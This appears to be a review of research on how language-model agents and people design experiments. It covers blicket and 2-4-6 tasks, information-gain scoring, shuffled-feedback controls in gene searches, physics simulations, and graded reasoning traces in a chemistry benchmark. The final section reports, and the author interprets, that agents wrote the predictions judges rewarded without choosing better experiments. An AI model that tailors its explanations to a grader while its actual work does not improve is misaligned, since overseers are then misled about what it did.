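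Every player found the "all needed" rule harder. DeepSeek-reasoner never failed on the "any one" rule but failed two-thirds of the time on the "all needed" rule, so a test with only "any one" rules would have ranked it level with GPT-5. The percentages for models are less certain than 24 trials would suggest, because Samiei and colleagues set the models to pick their most probable words, and the four repeats of each puzzle may therefore have been nearly identical.

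They conclude that even strong models generally remain below the "top humans" on "all needed" rules. But they defined top humans as people with perfect accuracy, and picked six for each rule, so a model could at best match this group, and only by making no mistakes. Compared with all 51 adults, GPT-5 did considerably better.

Running too few tests helps explain why some adults failed. On "all needed" rules, adults ran 9.6 tests on average, but those who succeeded averaged 11.2. The 17 who failed must therefore have averaged about six. Half of them had the right rule but the wrong objects. Models that got the objects wrong had usually misjudged only one of the four.

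Samiei and colleagues explain the extra tests by the ambiguity of "all needed" rules. If two objects start the machine together, either might have done it alone. This explanation holds for players who begin with few objects on the machine, as most did. Average adults moved gradually from testing single objects to pairs, while the top humans switched quickly. GPT-5 also changed the size of its tests as it went. But nobody had to start with single objects, so part of the difference between the rules comes from the players' habits.

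### Why the total gain says little

Samiei and colleagues scored each test by its realised gain. If N₀ hypotheses are possible at the start and Nₜ still fit the evidence after test t, the gain from that test is log₂(Nₜ₋₁/Nₜ). As with the water samples, the intermediate terms cancel when the gains are added, so the total gain from k tests is log₂(N₀/Nₖ). A player who reduces 32 hypotheses to one gains log₂ 32, or 5 bits, whether that takes five tests or 20. The total shows only whether a player collected enough evidence, so comparing two players who both did requires looking at how quickly they collected it.

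Five yes/no results can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so an ideal experimenter would need about five tests. In the runs they solved, adults took 11.2 tests on "all needed" rules and GPT-5 took 10.4, about twice as many as needed. DeepSeek-reasoner took 8.0 and o4-mini 7.5, but these averages cover only eight and six successful runs, respectively. Averaging only successful runs makes a player who stops early and is sometimes right look efficient.

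How fast a player gains information also depends partly on luck. Suppose a player tests each of the four objects alone. If either blicket starts the machine, the four tests gain all 5 bits. If the machine needs both, the same tests gain only log₂(32/12), or 1.4 bits. Faster gain on "any one" rules therefore does not show that players experimented more skilfully on them. EIG averages over the possible rules, so the first test has the same EIG in both cases.

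Prior knowledge can matter too. Every puzzle had exactly two blickets, so only 12 of the 32 hypotheses could be correct. A player who guessed this could stop sooner and still be right after gaining less than 5 bits of information.

The formula also assumes a fixed rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the blicket task in which the rule changes partway through. The evidence can eventually contradict every hypothesis on the player's list, so the number of remaining hypotheses falls to zero. The formula then gives the last test an infinite gain, even though the player has learned only that its list was wrong.

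Most importantly, the count of remaining hypotheses reflects what a perfect reasoner could conclude. A player who misremembers a result, or never thinks of the "all needed" rule, gets the same credit for the same tests as one who understood everything. GX-Chen and colleagues found that information gain predicted correct answers better than the other measures they tried, such as the number of different combinations tested. But some models failed even when given the ideal program's record, which contained 9 bits of evidence.

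### Learning from someone else's tests

The other two groups in Samiei and colleagues' study show how much can depend on the learner. Each person in them was paired with someone who chose their own tests, a design psychologists call a yoked control. One group, the observers, only watched their partner's tests and results. The other group, the proposers, suggested their own tests but received the results of their partner's tests. The next table gives the share of people who were right when the rule was "all needed".

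| Group | Right objects | Right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers, who chose tests and saw the results | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Observers, who watched an explorer | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers, who suggested tests but saw an explorer's results | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Explorers and observers saw identical evidence, so realised gain was the same within each pair, but explorers identified the objects far more often. Explorers may have learned more because their tests addressed the hypotheses they had in mind. But they could also continue until they were satisfied, while observers had to stop when their partner did, and people who only watch may pay less attention. The comparison does not show which of these explanations is correct or how much each contributes.

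The proposers' result is harder to interpret because it is unclear from the description by Samiei and colleagues whether proposers could see which objects their partner had tested. If they could not, they might have read each result as an answer to their own suggestion and been misled. The proposers' score of 0.12 is no better than picking two of the four objects at random, which would be right one time in six. Samiei and colleagues take the result as evidence that planning tests is of little use unless people also see what their own tests produce. Later experiments on agents use a related method, in which the tester shuffles the results among experiments.

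Samiei and colleagues did not report a yoked condition for the models. The nearest equivalent, GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with borrowed records, suggests that models differ from people. Adults did worse with another person's tests than with their own, whereas models did better with an ideal program's tests than with GPT-4o's. But the borrowed tests differed in quality. A fair comparison would give each model the record from another of its own runs.

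### The 2-4-6 task

In another classic puzzle, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people first guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. Psychologists later called this preference for evidence that agrees with one's guess confirmation bias.

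Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. They tested eight models but counted them as eleven, because three ran both with and without a thinking mode that allows reasoning before answering. Each model played 80 test episodes with 16 different rules, from "all three numbers are cubes" to "at least one number is odd". The model first sees one triple that fits the rule. It then guesses the rule and proposes a triple to test, up to 45 times. It learns whether each triple fits but not whether its guesses are right. A second model turns each guess into a short program that checks whether the next triple fits the guess.

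An episode counts as a success if any of the guesses is right, even if the model later abandons it, so luck and prior knowledge both help. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of episodes, each time with its first guess, made before it had tested anything, so its experiments added nothing to its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 73%, and only 9% of its first guesses were right, so most of its success came after testing.

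Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed to help people look for counterexamples. Under the first, the model must pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Under the second, it must find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that do not. The reported rise in average success, from 42% to 56%, matches only the results for the six models with thinking mode. For the other five, average success was 19% with the basic prompt, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt. The effect also varied with the type of rule. With the two-rule prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rose from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers but fell from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers.

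Models that ran more disconfirming tests generally succeeded more often, but the results of the three models that played in both modes show that there are other ways to reach a right answer.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, without thinking | The same, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
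| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With thinking switched on, all three models found more rules, and a much smaller share of their tests were disconfirming. They may have interpreted the results better or chosen more useful confirming tests. The share of disconfirming tests does not show which, because it counts all confirming tests equally.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried the prompt about opposites on a version of the blicket task. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 86% with thinking on. With thinking off, the model ran more disconfirming tests, but its success rate fell from 64% to 56%.

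### When a confirming test is the informative one

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a positive test strategy, meaning that people tend to test cases where they expect a "yes". Whether this is a mistake depends on how their guess relates to the true rule.

Suppose a player has seen 2, 4, 6 and guesses that all three numbers must be even. The true rule might be broader, such as "at least one number is even", or narrower, such as "all even and in increasing order". The next table shows the EIG of four tests when the player considers the guess and one rival rule equally likely.

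| Test | Does it agree with the guess? | EIG if the rival is broader (bits) | EIG if the rival is narrower (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 6, 8 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 5 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | No | 0 | 0 |

If the true rule is narrower than the guess, only a confirming test can expose the mistake, because every triple that breaks the guess also breaks the rule. If the true rule is broader, only a disconfirming test can do so. Wason's rule was broader than almost anything people would guess from 2, 4, 6, so confirming tests worked poorly in his task, though they can work well elsewhere. The last row also shows that a disconfirming test can be worthless. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's ratio because their hidden rules are generally broad.

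Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, used expected information gain to defend people's choices in another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is an even number on the other". Logically, only A and 7 can break the rule. But in early studies, as few as 4% of people chose exactly those two, and 46% chose A and 2.

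Oaksford and Chater treated the puzzle as a choice between two hypotheses about cards in general, that the rule always holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely and 10% of cards have an A. The next table gives the EIG of turning each card when even numbers are rare (10%) or common (50%) on cards without an A.

| Card | EIG if even numbers are rare (bits) | EIG if even numbers are common (bits) |
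|---|---|---|
| A | 0.758 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| K | 0 | 0 |

When even numbers are rare, turning over the 2 is expected to give three times as much information as turning over the 7. An A behind the 2 would be a striking coincidence unless the rule held, whereas the 7 will very probably have some other letter behind it whether or not the rule holds. Similarly, in a case of food poisoning, if few people ate the shellfish and few fell ill, asking the sick what they ate is more useful than asking the healthy. When even numbers are common, the 7 becomes the better choice, which is also the logical answer.

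Whether people were right therefore depends on what they assumed about cards they could not see. Critics argued that the account used the wrong standard of rationality and did not fit some experimental results. In a reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater proposed an equivalent measure to answer the first objection and modified their model to answer the second. Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan found some support for the general idea in a different task, where people had to learn a concept by testing examples. Trying to maximise information could explain participants' choices well.

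The same question arises for language models, because counting disconfirming tests does not show which rival rules the model was considering. Jhaveri and colleagues also gave three thinking models a list of 12 possible rules, described as equally likely, and allowed four tests. The prompt about opposites roughly doubled the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests for the two larger models, but Qwen3-14B's success rate stayed at 79% and Qwen3-32B's rose only from 77% to 79%. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved more, from 69% to 78%. With only 12 rules, a researcher could calculate the EIG of every test a model proposed to check whether the extra disconfirming tests were more informative than the ones they replaced.

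## Controlled tests of whether agents use their results or rely on prior knowledge

In the 2-4-6 task, every rule that GPT-4o found with the basic prompt was its first guess, made before it had tested any triples. Most tasks do not show so clearly whether a right answer came from experiments or from memory. Researchers test this by scrambling or withholding the agent's results, varying how much they tell it about the problem, or giving the simulated world unfamiliar laws.

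### What scrambled results can show

In a shuffled-feedback control, the agent runs its experiments as usual, but the software randomly reassigns the results among the experiments before the agent sees them. If the agent does as well on average as it did with the true results, its success came from what it already knew. If it does worse, it was using information about which experiment produced which result.

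This reasoning applies only when an agent does better than random choice. An agent that does no better than random with its real results will probably do no better with shuffled ones, so comparing the two can't show whether it relies on prior knowledge.

The control also needs a task in which choosing experiments based on earlier results improves performance. In the water-sample and outbreak examples, experiments fixed in advance work as well, or nearly as well, as adaptive ones, so scoring only the choice of experiments would show little difference between an agent that uses its results and one that ignores them. The control works better in a search, where each result helps determine what to try next.

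### A search for genes

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that searches for "hits", genes that have a particular effect on a cell when a biologist alters their activity. The agent proposes a batch of genes, reads the results and proposes another. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did 21% better on average than existing Bayesian optimisation methods, which fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next trial.

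Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether this agent learns from its results. They used five published datasets, each with measurements for more than 18,000 genes, so software could look up the outcome of any experiment. The agent tested 128 genes in each of five rounds. In the control runs, they randomised the measurements and the labels that marked each gene as a hit or a miss. The next table shows how many hits Claude 3.5 Sonnet found, averaged over five runs.

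| Dataset | Random choice | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 26.0 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 35.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 |
| Average | 30.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Claude found about 23 more hits than random choice whether or not the results it received were real, so its advantage came from what it already knew about genes. On the Sanchez data, it did no better than random choice. Roohani and colleagues had reported 60.7 hits on that data, almost twice as many as Gupta and colleagues found with the same published code. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have changed between the two studies.

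The two smaller models in the test provide little additional evidence. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.5 hits with true results and 39.1 with shuffled ones, and Qwen-2-7B averaged 27.8 and 30.0. Qwen did no better than random choice, so its result shows only that it failed at the task.

The table does not show how much the runs varied, so a small benefit from true results could have gone unnoticed. The agent also chose the first of its five batches before seeing any results, so true results could have improved only the other four. But an agent that trusted shuffled results would have been misled by them, which should have widened the gap between the true and shuffled conditions. The lack of a gap suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely ignored the results.

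Gupta and colleagues also searched for molecules with a desired property, such as solubility in water, but their main results include no shuffled runs for molecules. They left this agent out of the molecule searches because it could propose molecules outside the library and would have needed many retries. Their evidence that agents ignore feedback therefore comes only from tests on genes.

### Do classical methods always win?

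Gupta and colleagues also state that classical methods "consistently outperform" language-model agents. They tested two such methods. Linear UCB fits a linear model to the results and favours candidates whose predicted result is high or uncertain. A Gaussian process predicts each candidate's result from those of similar candidates. Both need each gene described as a list of numbers, called an embedding.

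In one comparison, the embeddings came from the same language model that ran the agent. Linear UCB beat the Qwen agent on all five datasets but the Llama agent on only three. The Gaussian process beat the Qwen agent on three datasets and the Llama agent on two. It found fewer hits than random choice on four of the five. Its scores are identical for the two models, even though their embeddings should differ, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

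A second comparison supports the claim better. In it, Linear UCB averaged 84.2 hits and beat every version of the agent on every dataset. The version that used Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 58.6. The scores differ from those in the first comparison, so the second probably used other embeddings, perhaps ones based on experiments with cancer cells. For molecules, the main results compare classical methods only with a hybrid, in which a language model names a few starting points and a program then picks similar candidates. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the hybrid beat both classical methods on one of three datasets.

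The word "consistently" is therefore accurate for one classical method with good embeddings, but not for classical methods in general. That one success still shows that the results contained useful information, so Claude's failure to benefit from them in the shuffled test was not simply due to there being nothing to learn.

None of these scores measures information gain. If an agent is 99% sure that a gene is a hit, testing it adds 0.99 hits on average but has an EIG of only 0.08 bits. Testing a gene with an even chance of being a hit adds half a hit on average and has an EIG of 1 bit. The first gene is therefore the better choice for finding hits, and the second is better for gaining information. The shuffled test examines whether the agent updates its beliefs after each result, which EIG assumes it does.

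### A newer model that does learn

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the test with newer models and a different dataset. The dataset contains microscope measurements of cells in which biologists had switched off one of about 8,000 genes. A gene counts as a hit if switching it off significantly changes a chosen measurement, such as the brightness of the nucleus. Agents had ten rounds of 100 genes each, and the researchers ran each condition ten times for each of ten measurements. The next table gives the average number of hits for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

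| What the agent saw | Hits |
|---|---|
| No results | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |

Random choice found 11.0. True results gave Sonnet 4.6 an advantage of 10.9 hits over shuffled ones, and the difference was positive for all ten measurements. The run without results helps to interpret this figure. Seeing true results added 8.9 hits, and the other 2.0 came from the harm done by false ones, although that part could be chance. (The abstract gives a larger advantage of 13.0, but it compares an agent that also received more detailed measurements with the shuffled version of the simpler agent.)

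The software may account for part of the improvement. Related genes often have names that begin with the same letters, so the program counted the most common opening letters among the hits and added the top five to the prompt. Shuffling the labels also scrambles this hint, so the difference of 10.9 combines the model's own use of the results with the effect of the hint. A run with true labels and no hint would separate the two. The benefit varied widely. True results raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1 on one measurement, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another. Wainrib and colleagues found the largest gains where hits clustered in gene families, which is also where the hint would help most.

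Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly older model from September 2025, found 20.1 hits without seeing its results and 21.8 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, when it saw its results, 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the software filled their places at random. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have understood the results and still wasted much of its budget. Wainrib and colleagues point out that the newer model may also know more biology or handle long prompts better, so they cannot say which change explains the difference between the models.

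### Leaving the results out

A tester can also withhold results instead of shuffling them. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Biology-in-the-loop* with five models from 2026 on 20 published gene searches, again in ten rounds of 100 genes. In the control, the agent still saw which genes it had tested but not which were hits. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as random choice.

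| Model | Score with hit labels | Score without | Share of the advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 80% |

Every model did worse without labels, which is evidence that current models use their results. But their scores fell by only 7% to 12%, and at least four-fifths of each model's advantage over chance remained.

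Two features of the test favour prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues selected searches in which a language model could already predict some hits from the description alone. The searches also come from work published in 2022 and 2023, so the hits may have appeared in the models' training data. In less familiar searches, feedback might account for more of an agent's success. Even so, the models left useful information unused. A small network trained on 1,349 earlier searches gained substantially more from seeing results than the language models did.

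### One recommendation or many

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested a different use of feedback on 36 published datasets of protein variants. A statistical program learned to predict how well each variant works, starting with 96 measurements and receiving 96 more in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5 read reports on the program's errors and adjusted its settings, including the rule for choosing the next measurements, but did not pick individual variants.

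In the control, Opus 5 made one recommendation in the first round and never revised it. Repeated feedback gave no detectable advantage over this control. It changed the score for ranking unseen variants, about 0.6 in both conditions, by −0.011 (95% interval −0.028 to 0.007). The two conditions were also almost equal at picking out the best variants. These results are consistent with at most a small benefit from repeated feedback on either measure.

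The result doesn't conflict with the gene studies, because the program learned from every new measurement in both conditions and the control removed only the language model's later revisions. Opus 5 with full control also did no better on the ranking score than random changes to the settings, so there was little success to explain. Its changes did improve the ranking when the program chose measurements at random, but Zeng and Luo did not run the single-recommendation control for that version. When Opus 5 controlled only the choice of measurements, Zeng and Luo detected no advantage over a standard fixed rule.

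### Why the gene studies disagree

Newer models probably explain part of the difference between the results of Gupta and colleagues and those of the two later gene studies. The comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which used the same dataset and prompts, supports this. But model generation cannot explain the whole difference, because Sonnet 4.6 lost 30% of its hits when it had no access to its results, while the five models that Edwards and colleagues tested, also from 2026, lost at most 12%.

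Differences in prior knowledge may explain some of this second gap. Without results, Sonnet 4.6 found 1.9 times as many hits as random choice, while the five models found between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many. Prior knowledge helps a model less when it is given a technical measurement of cell images than when it is given a description of a drug or a virus, so the model has more to learn from the results. The hint about gene names could also have increased Sonnet 4.6's gain.

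The choice between shuffled and missing results matters less. Shuffled results can mislead an agent, so comparing them with true results tends to exaggerate the benefit of feedback. For Sonnet 4.6, the two controls gave similar figures, 10.9 and 8.9 hits. The choice of control also cannot explain the null result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Gupta and colleagues used shuffled results, which should have produced the larger gap.

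The evidence suggests that the 2024 agent relied almost entirely on prior knowledge. Agents in 2026 seem to learn something from their results, but in familiar searches most of their success still seems to come from prior knowledge. The evidence does not show that any of these agents chose experiments in order to learn.

### Telling the agent less

A tester can also leave the results unchanged and vary what the agent is told about the problem. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos et al., 2025) turns 97 physics problems into small simulations. The agent can run up to 100 experiments, setting the inputs and observing the output, to find the equation that connects them. At level 1, it receives a description of the situation, an explanation of each variable and the usual symbols, such as m for mass. Level 2 removes the description of the situation, level 3 also removes the explanations, and level 4 also replaces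 the symbols with names like "var_1".

BoxingGym made a similar comparison between runs with and without subject knowledge, but some of its simulations contradicted ordinary knowledge. Here the extra information is correct. The next table shows the share of problems each model solved and the average number of experiments in successful runs.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Experiments, level 1 → level 4 |
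|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% | 10.6 → 20.6 |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% | 7.2 → 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% | 7.5 → 10.9 |

At level 1, an agent could in principle derive the equation from the description without running any experiments, so a high score there is weak evidence of skill at experimenting. At level 4, an agent can hardly recognise the problem, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved more than a quarter of the problems. In its successful runs at level 4, Gemini used nearly twice as many experiments as at level 1, and o4-mini used nearly three times as many. These two models could therefore find some equations mainly from data, without being told what the variables meant.

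The fall in success from level 1 to level 4 is harder to interpret. If the description narrows 1,024 equally likely equations to 16, an agent given the description needs 4 bits from its experiments and one without it needs 10, so even an ideal experimenter would find level 4 harder. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models cannot design effective experiments for complex problems, because the two stronger models solved problems with ten or more variables only at level 1. But the models may have collected good data and failed to find the equation that fitted it. Giving them data from well-designed experiments would have shown which step went wrong.

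Models sometimes solved a problem at level 4 but failed the same problem at level 1, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that models use prior knowledge inconsistently. The success rates all match whole numbers of problems out of 97, which suggests that each model tried each problem once per level. If so, chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern.

### Worlds with different laws

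A model can still recognise a familiar equation in the data when the variable names are hidden, so a stricter control changes the equation itself. NewtonBench does this by altering well-known laws in 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models reached about 30% accuracy on NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that a very small amount of measurement noise halved their performance. An agent cannot pass by reciting the textbook law, but the altered laws keep the general form of the originals, so knowledge of physics still narrows the search a great deal.

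Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds with stranger laws. In some, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In another, the force between particles periodically reverses direction. The agent chooses the starting position, speed and charge of test particles and when to measure them, and the measurements are slightly noisy. The benchmark allows 16 rounds of experiments, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which used three of its worlds. The agent then submits a written explanation of the law and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes if the program's mean squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variance in their paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the explanations using criteria written by experts.

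The strongest of 11 models passed only about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed when they had to discover something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations of the law, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without rethinking the underlying picture of the world.

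An agent can't recall the right answer when the laws are unfamiliar, but its prior knowledge can still mislead it. An agent that expects ordinary gravity may choose experiments that would be informative if gravity were ordinary. In the world where the force reverses, short measurements could look normal, and only an agent that suspected a change over time would have a reason to measure for longer. An agent that fails there may have lacked the right hypothesis, even if it chose well among the hypotheses it had.

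The benchmark also has a randomised mode, which controls for the choice of experiments. Software picks the particles' starting conditions at random, and the agent only interprets the results and proposes laws. The yoked control in the blicket study is similar, except that its experiments come from another learner. If an agent does better when it chooses its own experiments, its choices were better than random ones.

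Open-source models performed about equally well in both modes. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that these models are poor at both designing informative experiments and drawing conclusions from the data. The second weakness makes the first harder to measure, since an agent that cannot interpret good data will gain little from choosing it. Random starting conditions may also be fairly informative in some worlds, as random counting times were in the outbreak example. The control shows that these models gained little from making their own choices, but measuring how much they could have gained would require an ideal experimenter or a calculation of EIG.

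In these worlds, the prompt warns the agent that the laws of physics may differ from our own. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gave its agents no research task and no hint that anything was unusual. They could move objects and build tools in simulated worlds with altered laws, but only one of 12 models discovered any of those laws. We can't tell from the number of discoveries alone whether the other models failed to notice anything odd or noticed it but never tested it properly.

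## What reasoning records and expert judges show

Most agents write text called a reasoning trace before they act. The trace may help explain why an agent chose an experiment, and in a world with altered physical laws it could show whether the agent noticed anything odd. Some researchers grade traces separately from results. Others ask scientists or other language models how good a proposed experiment looks.

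### Twenty mechanisms and five experiments

The chemistry benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues records both reasoning traces and results. Its simulator contains 200 reactions in which a catalyst turns a starting material, the substrate, into a product. Twenty mechanisms could explain each reaction. They differ in details such as whether the catalyst has to be activated first, works in pairs or gradually stops working. In each of five rounds, the agent sets the starting amounts of substrate, catalyst and product. The simulator then takes noisy measurements at six times and fits all 20 mechanisms to the data so far. The agent sees how well each mechanism fits, but never the measurements.

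A run counts as correct if the true mechanism fits the collected data best after the fifth round. The agent's conclusion does not affect the score, so a lucky final guess cannot help. This measures almost only the agent's choice of experiments. It is weak evidence of whether an agent could interpret raw data, because the simulator does most of the updating. The next table shows the share of correct runs for nine of the ten agents and two simple methods.

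| Who chose the experiments | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Five evenly spread experiments | 46.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The tenth agent, Mistral Large 3, did about as well as Bayesian optimisation. With 200 reactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the evenly spread experiments is about three standard errors, while Claude Opus 4.7's is about one. So the two Gemini models clearly gained from adapting to their results, and the evidence for the other agents is weak or negative.

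Bayesian optimisation is an undemanding baseline here. It searches for the starting amounts that leave the least uncertainty about the mechanism, but it uses no knowledge of the mechanisms and has at most four results to work from. Uncertainty also tends to fall as data accumulate, whatever the starting amounts, so a late experiment can look better than an early one just because it came later.

The best performer was a program that chose experiments by approximate EIG. After each round, it took the best-fitting version of every mechanism and simulated 100 possible experiments. For each experiment, it treated each mechanism in turn as the true one, calculated how much uncertainty, measured as entropy, would remain, and averaged the results. It then ran the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy. The calculation is approximate because it keeps each mechanism's rate constants fixed.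 A wrong mechanism might also fit the new data if its constants were adjusted, so the program probably overestimates how well an experiment would distinguish the mechanisms.

Even with this rough calculation, the program chose better experiments than the strongest agent. But it could simulate every mechanism before choosing, and the agents had no such tool. An agent that could run code might have found these better experiments by doing the same calculation.

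### Grading the written reasoning

To find out where weaker agents went wrong, Kuroki and colleagues divided the reasoning into four steps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored each step from 0 to 2 in 1,200 traces, 120 from each agent. The researchers excluded the scores each model gave its own traces.

| Step | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Belief update | The trace names the mechanisms that currently fit best |
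| Hypothesis discrimination | It identifies the specific reaction step, or state of the catalyst, on which they differ |
| Experiment design | The proposed experiment directly tests that difference |
| Prediction | The trace says what each mechanism would produce, in terms that a chemist could observe |

Nearly all the agents did well on belief update, and most did well on hypothesis discrimination. Scores for experiment design and prediction varied much more. Across the ten agents, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the design score (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00) and 0.74 with the prediction score (0.22 to 0.96).

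These correlations compare whole models, so they do not show that, within one model's runs, the experiments with higher grades were more informative. A generally stronger model may both explain itself better and choose better experiments. The judges saw the definitions of the mechanisms, each mechanism's fit before the experiment, and the agent's text, but not how informative the experiment turned out to be. Calculating the approximate EIG of each graded experiment would have directly tested whether higher grades went with more informative experiments.

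Two traces from the same reaction show what the judges rewarded. In both, the data favoured three mechanisms: the true one, in which the catalyst activates irreversibly; one in which activation is reversible; and one in which the catalyst must bind an extra substrate molecule before it can work. A fourth mechanism, in which catalyst molecules pair up, was less likely.

In one trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an experiment with very little substrate and an equal amount of catalyst. Its reasoning was that the reaction should stall if the catalyst needs an extra substrate molecule, because almost no free substrate would be left, but should continue if the catalyst only needs activating. The trace got full marks on all four steps.

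Mistral Large 3 correctly identified that its two leading candidate mechanisms differed in whether activation was reversible. It then proposed adding some product, to see whether this would "reset" the catalyst, and slightly raising the amount of catalyst. But product plays no part in the activation step of either mechanism, and the model did not specify in its trace what result would distinguish them. It got full marks for the first two steps in the table and half marks for the design and the prediction.

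The first trace is clearly better reasoned, but its experiment also had limits. If the three leading mechanisms were equally likely, the starting uncertainty would be 1.585 bits. An experiment that perfectly separated the extra-substrate mechanism from the other two would have an EIG of 0.918 bits. It would not help distinguish the two activation mechanisms, one of which was the true one. Mistral's experiment might have been more informative than its explanation suggested, since adding product could help separate mechanisms absent from the trace.

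### Do chemists agree with the judges?

Two chemists from the researchers' laboratory scored experiment design and prediction in 60 of the traces without knowing which model had written them or how the model judges had scored them. The table below shows rank correlations between the scores. The columns for averages compare the ten agents' mean scores, and the other columns compare individual traces.

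| Who is compared | Design, averages | Design, single traces | Prediction, averages | Prediction, single traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two chemists | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Chemist 1 and the models | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Chemist 2 and the models | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

On prediction, the model judges agreed with the chemists about as well as the chemists agreed with each other. On design, however, the chemists agreed with each other more than with the models on single traces, and for the agents' averages, the intervals around 0.60 and 0.58 both include zero. Kuroki and colleagues therefore call their evidence of a weakness in experiment design tentative.

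When both model judges gave a design full marks, the chemists nearly always did too. But no design in the sample got a zero from both models, so it is unclear whether they would recognise a useless experiment. The chemists and the models also applied the same scoring guide to the same text, so even perfect agreement would only show that models apply the guide as chemists do, not that experiments with high scores gain more information.

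### Better explanations without better experiments

Kuroki and colleagues also changed the prompt for nine of the agents, explicitly telling them to carry out the four steps. Prediction scores improved for all nine, while design scores changed less, rising for some agents and falling for others. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine, but the changes ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero.

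The intervals are wide, typically about eight points either side of the estimate, so the new prompt may have helped or harmed some models. But there is no sign that accuracy rose along with the quality of the written predictions. The simplest explanation is that the agents wrote the predictions the judges were looking for and kept choosing experiments much as before.

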